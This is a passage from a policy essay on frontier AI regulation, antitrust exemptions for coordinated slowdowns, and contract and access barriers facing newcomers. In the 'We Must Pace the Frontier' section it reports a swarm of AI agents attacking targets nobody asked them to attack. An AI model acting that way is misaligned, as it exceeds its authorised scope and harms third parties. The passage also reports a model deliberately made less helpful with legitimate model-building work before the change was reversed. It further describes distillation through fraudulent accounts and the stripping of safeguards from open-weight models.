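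Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two new models anyway. Its June 12 directive barred non-US nationals from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, and the government lifted the last restrictions on June 30. Kahn calls this essentially a licensing regime that the government denies having, and says officials seem to be inventing the rules as they go.

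Officials decided whether Anthropic could sell its models even though the United States had no licensing law, which complicates the objection that licensing gives officials too much discretion. Under a statute, developers would at least know what they had to prove. The episode also didn't protect the leading firms, since it led some of Anthropic's potential customers to consider switching to open-source models.

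### OpenAI's national and international proposals

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the same day as the order. Under the plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

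So OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked in 2023 for an agency that could take licences away, wanted one in 2026 that couldn't stop a release. The four approaches differ mainly in how much they require and whether the government can say no:

| Proposal | What developers must do | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Get a licence above a set level of capability | Yes |
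| Executive order, June 2026 | Nothing; review is voluntary | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Submit the most capable models for evaluation before release | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Publish reports and engage an outside evaluator | Yes, after specified failures or findings |

OpenAI's version would be less likely than Altman's licence to delay an entrant, but less likely to stop a reckless developer. A company could read a report that its model might help make a pandemic virus, publish a reply and release the model. Bad publicity and possible lawsuits would be a real deterrent for a large public company but a weak one for a developer with little to lose.

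In September OpenAI asked Congress to act before the end of its session. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and said the rules should not entrench incumbents. He also called for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. He argued that the United States would have to set credible standards at home to lead abroad.

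In July, Altman had called for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane had earlier suggested such a body could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency.

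Of all these ideas, the forum could do the most to entrench the leading developers. A company that didn't meet its standards might lose access to the technology itself, not just permission to sell a product. If the leaders supplied the experts, they could make their own practices conditions of membership. But the forum could reduce concentration if it gave compliant newcomers access to models the leaders would rather keep to themselves. Altman's proposal is too general to tell which would happen.

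### Where the leaders could still gain

The usual accusation is that such rules would be too expensive for anyone but the leaders. David Sacks, an investor who used to be Trump's AI adviser, made it against Anthropic in August 2026, saying that the company was using fear to get regulations that only it could easily follow. He predicted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with long queues of models waiting for approval. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

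On direct costs, the framework supports Amodei's position. It exempts most developers, and its fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta could afford to comply as easily as Anthropic, so the rules wouldn't leave Anthropic alone in the market. If outside reviews delayed the leading firms, an exempt developer with a slightly weaker model might win some of their customers.

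Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though each has to follow food safety and labour rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier developer. When only a handful of companies in the world could become serious challengers, deterring two of them does more harm than can be offset by exempting hundreds of companies that would never have tried.

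The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* criticizes the proposal more sharply, arguing that the leading laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a law would add little to their burden, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This is unfair with regard to start-ups, because Lehane would exempt them, but it describes well what would happen to a company that had just lost its exemption.

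Blocking powers could also hurt newcomers more than leaders, since a leader like Halden could keep selling its previous model while a challenger waited to release its first. Anthropic's plan would reduce the risk of arbitrary treatment by requiring the same standards for models of equal capability, but the same delay could still cost a challenger more. A legal deadline like the one OpenAI proposes for CAISI would help more by limiting the delay.

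Less noticed provisions may matter as much. Anthropic wants covered developers to have channels for reporting unauthorised distillation of their models to the agency and to one another. Distillation helps followers keep up with the leading developers. Anthropic has a security reason for the proposal, since it fears that Chinese developers use distillation to get around the shortage of chips. But better detection would also protect the leaders' commercial advantage, over American start-ups as well as Chinese companies.

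OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That is reasonable for a buyer with secrets to protect, but a second-tier developer could be exempt from the law and still need an evaluation to win a government contract. If banks and hospitals copied the policy, any developer that wanted large customers would in practice need one too. A small developer might benefit from the chance to prove that its model was safe, if it could find an available evaluator and afford the fee.

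### Open-weight releases

A size exemption doesn't resolve open-weight developers' complaint about Anthropic's framework, under which an evaluator judges the danger of a model with its safeguards in place. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can screen requests, block suspicious ones and add new protections later. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the screening, and Kahn reports that an attacker who has the weights can always find a way past safeguards trained into the model.

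A closed model could therefore pass because its safeguards work, while an equally capable open model fails because its safeguards don't last. Applying the same test to everyone could amount to a limit on the capability of large developers' open-weight releases. That limit may be justified, since nobody can recall a published model, but it would also remove some of the leading firms' cheapest competition.

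The issue became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials considered action against open models. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position that could benefit them both. Two days later, OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere and more than 200 other organisations in signing a letter defending open weights, which Anthropic did not sign.

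The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. But it argues that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' ones, and open models let many teams look for weaknesses. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" that would reduce competition or drive innovation overseas. (Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when models are cheap, so they have interests of their own.)

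In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He agreed that open models help customers and, at least for some uses, competition. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, since a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wanted tests to determine whether a particular open model was too dangerous.

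Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* calls a testing requirement defensible in principle but notes that it suits a well-funded developer. The effect on smaller developers depends largely on which models need testing. In June, Anthropic proposed covering only large companies. In July, Amodei proposed covering every sufficiently capable model, though he expected start-ups and universities to fall below the threshold. The two rules would cover the same developers only while small companies can't build models that capable.

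That is becoming less certain as training gets cheaper, and Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense in future. If Congress kept the size thresholds, a small company could publish a model without the evaluation that Anthropic would need for the same model, and the company's low revenue wouldn't make the model any less harmful. If Congress switched to a capability threshold, the small company would have to find an evaluator and wait for the evaluation. Public funding could cover the fee, but it couldn't prevent users from removing an open model's safeguards.

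## Agreements to slow AI development and the antitrust exemption

Leading developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for a government to block a release. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed versions of this in 2026. An agreement might give safety researchers time they need. But it would commit competitors to holding back their products, as cartels do, and American antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements.

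### Why rivals might all prefer to slow down

Suppose Halden, the invented market leader, has one equally strong rival, Tarn. Customers pay the two companies $40 billion a year in total. Each company spends $15 billion a year on research if it races and $8 billion if it slows down. They share the revenue equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one slows down, the other takes $30 billion. Ignoring all other costs, their profits in billions of dollars are:

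| | Tarn races | Tarn slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Halden races | Halden 5, Tarn 5 | Halden 15, Tarn 2 |
| Halden slows down | Halden 2, Tarn 15 | Halden 12, Tarn 12 |

Halden and Tarn each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn $5 billion, although each would earn $12 billion if both slowed down. Something similar happened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

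Whether a slowdown benefits society depends on how much safer the extra time makes AI. Suppose racing carries a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs bystanders $1 trillion. If slowing down halves that chance, it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm a year. Suppose it also saves the companies $14 billion a year in research and deprives customers of improvements worth $20 billion. Society is then $4 billion a year better off. But if slowing down doesn't make an accident less likely, society is $6 billion a year worse off. The companies save $14 billion either way, so their support for a slowdown isn't evidence that it would make anyone safer.

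### Investment, prices and relative positions

The companies would probably save less than this at first. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so if it did less research, it would still have to pay for the chips. It would probably use them to serve more customers, and if other developers did the same, prices might fall for a while. In the longer run, an agreement would tend to keep prices up, because new models push down the prices of older ones and there would be fewer new models. Investors might also pay for fewer data centres if they expected developers to need less computing power for research.

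The effect on the companies' ranking depends on what they agree to limit. Suppose three developers score 100, 80 and 60 on some measure of capability, and each would normally gain 20 points in a year. Their scores after a year would be:

| Agreement | Leader | Follower | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone halts | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 110 | 90 | 70 |
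| Nobody may exceed 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

A halt or a common speed limit keeps the leader ahead, while a ceiling lets the others catch up. A leader that cared only about its commercial position would therefore prefer a halt. A speed limit could still help followers by stopping the lead from growing, if the leader would otherwise have used its better AI to do research faster and faster.

### Developers outside the agreement

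An agreement does less good and less harm if developers outside it can carry on. Chinese developers are only months behind, so a six-month halt by the leading American companies could put a Chinese developer in front. The American companies would lose customers and couldn't raise prices much. The danger might not fall, since a less careful company could then have the most capable model. In an essay Felstead quotes, Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up".

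The leaders therefore have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to want outsiders bound too. A binding ceiling would barely affect an entrant until it got close to the frontier. A binding halt would hurt the entrant far more, because it would have to stop with an inferior model while the leaders kept selling better ones. Private companies can't normally impose either limit on an unwilling competitor. They could ask a government to impose one, or they could agree with chip and cloud suppliers to refuse service to anyone who didn't comply, which would be a boycott.

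Developers left out of the talks can also lose out. The participants would choose how to measure capability, where to set the limit and who checks compliance, and they would learn much about one another's plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety information, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has no start-up members, and SpaceXAI doesn't belong either, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). If a group like this wrote a limit that Congress later made law, an entrant would have to comply with a rule that suited its competitors' methods.

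### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts don't apply this literally, since almost any contract restrains somebody. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output.

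A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on its design, and illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that scheme, testers check models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and the other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The scheme could take several forms:

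- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

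Firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were. Inspectors who prevent cheating on a safety agreement would also make a cartel more stable, because secret cheating often causes cartels to collapse.

Even under the rule of reason, a company couldn't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

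There is a reasonable case for treating AI differently. The engineers' clients could choose to pay more for a safer building, whereas the victims of an AI disaster might have had no dealings with the company. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic for this reason, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test the argument. A losing company could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

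Companies can ask antitrust agencies about a planned arrangement before carrying it out. The Justice Department issues business review letters, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, and neither prevents anyone else from suing.

General guidance has become scarcer too. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them, and in February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new ones. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, used that inquiry to ask for guidance on AI safety. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) complained that unclear rules hurt small companies most, since an investigation can be ruinously expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

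### The Schiff–Banks exemption

Congress had dealt with a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies were still nervous, so Congress stated in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that such sharing doesn't violate the antitrust laws.

On July 13, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed adding an AI version to the annual defence bill. It covered only serious security risks from AI, and theft and unauthorised access, including by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The security risks were limited to AI that does any of the following: helps someone build weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human control, or improves itself in a way that creates one of those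 dangers.

But the amendment would have allowed much more than exchanging warnings about threats. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) protects companies that share information or help one another with a covered risk. It also protects companies that exchange information to coordinate "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI, which could cover a joint slowdown.

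The safeguards are fairly strict. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security purposes, and that no more than an insubstantial part of what it shared served any other purpose. It would need internal controls to stop staff from using the information commercially. Before coordinating a delay, the companies would have to tell the Attorney General what the risk was and how far the restriction would go.

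The amendment has gaps, though. The Attorney General would receive a notice but wouldn't have to approve the plan. The notices are also exempt from disclosure, so an entrant might never learn that its competitors had agreed to delay something. And the clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts refers only to the information-sharing part. Companies that fixed prices under cover of a delay should still fail the test of acting only for security, but repeating the clause for delays would have made this certain.

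The Senate set the amendment aside for possible later consideration, as it did with more than 100 others that day. On July 23, Schiff, Banks and two members of the House introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let the Justice Department ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks, even if the companies had acted in good faith. Just Security's article argues that these protections make abuse "highly unlikely". (Its authors had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors.)

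In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill. By then the subject had become much more contentious because Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a broader exemption.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June, Anthropic said it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In mid-September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over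 computers across the whole internet.

He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This claim is crucial to deciding whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm to customers, and it rests largely on his judgement of how quickly safety research can progress.

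His plan had three parts:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
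3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. They may have shared Amodei's fears, or they may also have liked the idea of a less expensive race. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei was sincere, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and objected to letting the industry police itself. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, was also sceptical.

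AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Opposition grew in October. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", the same article reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

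Amodei's plan is open to this criticism because limiting the rate of progress would tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking. But a slowdown that left Chinese developers free to catch up would probably do little to protect the companies, and Amodei had not proposed raising prices or stopping entrants from training models. The administration's criticism would be strongest if the companies obtained an exemption for private talks and then persuaded the government to impose the results on everyone else. The White House did not reject the whole plan. Amodei later wrote that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

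### Speed limits and capability limits

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI could improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still thought that stopping development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the law.

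Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment.

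These decisions don't raise the same antitrust problem, because Anthropic made them alone. They also put Anthropic at a disadvantage if competitors don't follow, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than a proposal that would bind everyone. But as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the voluntary wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The gap roughly fits the example of Halden and Tarn, in which a company can accept a much greater slowdown if its rival has to slow down too.

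Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, though a cartel theorist might take the rise as a sign that investors expected less competition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly political reception for the essay outside Anthropic.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and raise them in steps, each time only after putting adequate safeguards in place. Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition "helps prevent a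 concentration of power". Limits are easier to reconcile with that belief than a halt, since trailing developers could keep improving until they reached them.

A ceiling needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Models read text in small pieces called tokens and estimate the probability of each possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss and perplexity are:

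L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one quarter, the perplexity falls to 4. A limit would therefore forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity until they had met a safety milestone.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures and admitted that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was a much better guide to capability than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and a limit on computing power would miss those gains.

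On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. Companies could also manipulate it, and a company that had reached the limit could move its effort into reinforcement learning, so its models might keep getting more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

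The choice of measure would also affect competition. A limit on perplexity would do more to hold back a company that was unusually good at the first stage of training than one that relied on reinforcement learning. Competitors negotiating over the measure would therefore be negotiating over their own advantages, even if they talked only about safety. Using several measures would make the limit harder to evade but give the companies more to bargain over.

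According to Kaplan, Pachocki's idea was that companies could individually adopt "common limits". The legal risk depends on whether the companies agree on those limits with one another. A company that publishes a limit and keeps to it whatever its competitors do has made no agreement, but companies that negotiate a limit and promise one another not to exceed it probably have. A court can also infer an agreement from companies' behaviour, even if they have signed nothing.

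### Which agreements need an exemption

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most resisted a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that Congress would write political compromises into a statute that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily withdraw guidance. At least one was open to an exemption. The panel was not a representative poll, but the experts' caution is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby whose members might benefit from looser rules.

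Sharing information about threats needs an exemption least, since much of it is probably legal already, but companies are still cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust worries may keep unreleased models out of such tests.

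Clear guidance and quick business review letters might solve most of this. But according to Just Security's article, guidance can't stop private lawsuits, and companies remained hesitant to share cybersecurity information after the 2014 statement. A short statute limited to threat information would therefore be defensible. It should leave out customers' prices and release dates, which companies don't need to warn one another about an attack. The Schiff–Banks text covers only distillation that benefits a hostile state or creates one of the listed dangers, so a group of leading companies couldn't use it just to stop an American start-up from copying a harmless skill.

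Common safety standards mostly don't need an exemption either. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and one of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation could handle AI safety under existing law. A standard restricts competition very little if it describes how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and leaves each company to decide when to release its model. The legal risk grows if the companies also agree to delay products that fail, or to refuse to deal with anyone who ignores the standard. Companies outside the leading group would be better protected if they could help write the standard and use the tests on the same terms as the leaders.

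Agreements to limit capability, or to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, are the most plausible candidates for an exemption, because companies would be promising to hold back products and courts might not consider their reasons. Guidance would help less with these agreements, since it can't protect the companies from private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. But these agreements can also do the most harm to customers and entrants, so notifying the Attorney General seems a weak safeguard. An exemption would be easier to justify if it required public approval, expired after a fixed period and let excluded developers object.

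Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another. A law would also bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. The leading companies would still lobby Congress over where to put the limit, but they wouldn't have permission to settle it among themselves.

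## Barriers made by contracts, restricted access, copyright and export controls

A developer can hold a newcomer back without an agreement with its competitors or an act of Congress. It can put a restriction in the contract that every customer accepts, sell its best model only to customers it has picked, or buy up the chips and hire the people a newcomer needs. Copyright, export and purchasing rules can also hold newcomers back, even though governments and courts adopted them for other reasons.

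### Terms of service and distillation

Pico, the invented newcomer, might build its first products on a leading developer's model. If it chose Claude, it would have to accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training a competing model, without Anthropic's approval. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output in a similar way, with some exceptions. Read literally, Anthropic's clause covers more each time the company enters a new market. Anthropic now sells a tool that scans software for security flaws, so a start-up that built its own scanner on Claude might be in breach.

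Courts may not uphold such terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, see good reasons to leave many of them unenforceable, and think clauses restricting competition would probably be the hardest to enforce. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction. Suspension may be enough to enforce the terms, though. Anthropic can cut off any customer it reasonably believes has broken the clause, and under the contract it owes nothing for the customer's lost profits. A start-up whose only product runs on Claude might fail before it could contest the suspension.

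Developers mostly use these terms against distillation, which can take little data. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

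Anthropic can't identify distillers, who train their own models on Claude's outputs, from a single request, because many other people also ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks instead for tens of thousands of variations on one request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same skill. It has also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often posed as one of these, and this puts some of the burden of catching distillers on honest newcomers.

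Anthropic argues that a model copied through distillation is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also says openly that distillation lets foreign developers close the competitive lead that export controls are meant to preserve.

The American government is also trying to stop foreign companies from distilling American models. In April 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract key features of these models, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies advised American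 developers to alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers and to share intelligence with one another. China's Commerce Ministry replied that Washington was trying to monopolise computing power and suppress competition, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures suggest that some developers rely on it much more than others. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for a little over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total, though DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

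By November the defences seemed to be slowing at least one competitor. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had failed to release its next flagship model on schedule, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. This explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and in the same week Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. A company also has less reason to complain about losing a shortcut based on fake accounts than about losing the chance to compete by its own efforts.

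The safety argument explains why Anthropic would refuse to let a developer that strips out safeguards train on Claude's answers, but not why it would refuse a start-up that has equally good safeguards and would pay for the answers. If Anthropic approved requests from such start-ups, that would be good evidence that safety is the main reason for the clause. If it refused them all, commercial protection would be the likelier explanation.

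In June 2026 Anthropic went further and made Claude Fable 5 less helpful to people building frontier language models, for example with large-scale training systems or chip design. Anthropic wrote in the model's safety documentation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. But the limit depended on what a customer asked about, so it would also have affected a careful American start-up. After a backlash, Anthropic changed course and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

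### Mythos Preview and its chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because attackers could use it to find security flaws. Instead, it offered the model to a group of companies for defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. By June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

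Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that the project could also damage competition. Google could secure its browser while smaller browser makers had to wait, and CrowdStrike got a tool that smaller security firms lacked. She thinks the project might violate the Sherman Act, either because the partners share information or because they jointly refuse to deal with outsiders. The second theory looks weaker because a single company can usually choose its own customers, and Singh doesn't show that the partners agreed with one another to keep anyone out.

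Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing a dangerous tool by the number of people an attack could affect is sensible, but it favours large companies. A browser with two million users can't qualify on that basis, however well its maker runs it.

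The partners' head start was short. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone. It charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. A company trying to profit from scarcity would probably have waited longer and charged more. The timing is a little odd, though, because on June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. A week later it declared its safeguards robust enough. It may have finished testing them in between, but outsiders had no way to check.

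Anthropic still reserves a version with fewer safeguards, now called Mythos 5.2, for vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply for access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its cyber models. Most other customers lose little from these restrictions. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model scored 74.6 per cent and the restricted one 75.3 per cent. The loss can be much greater in the fields the safeguards cover. When Fable 5 came out, it passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, so a young drug company outside the trusted programme couldn't use Anthropic's best model for its main work.

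The partners' usage records would help show whether they got protection or a commercial advantage. Fixing a flaw in an existing browser is plainly defensive. Anthropic also counts rebuilding old software in safer programming languages as defence, but a partner that does this also gets a better product. Rejected applications would be just as informative. A small security firm that met the same security requirements as CrowdStrike and was still turned away would have good grounds to object. If a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone and no harm followed, continued restrictions would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

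Singh suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department could limit how long the exclusivity lasts and what information the partners exchange, and check that their shared practices don't become standards that outsiders can't meet. The department handled similar requests from medical suppliers quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Chips, cloud capacity and staff

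A developer could shut out a competitor more directly by paying a cloud company to serve nobody else. This seems uncommon. Barnett (2026) finds that AI developers typically work with several large platforms on non-exclusive terms, and sees little basis for antitrust action so far. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years but gave up that exclusivity in January 2025. That contract restricted OpenAI, which couldn't buy computing power elsewhere, more than it restricted OpenAI's competitors.

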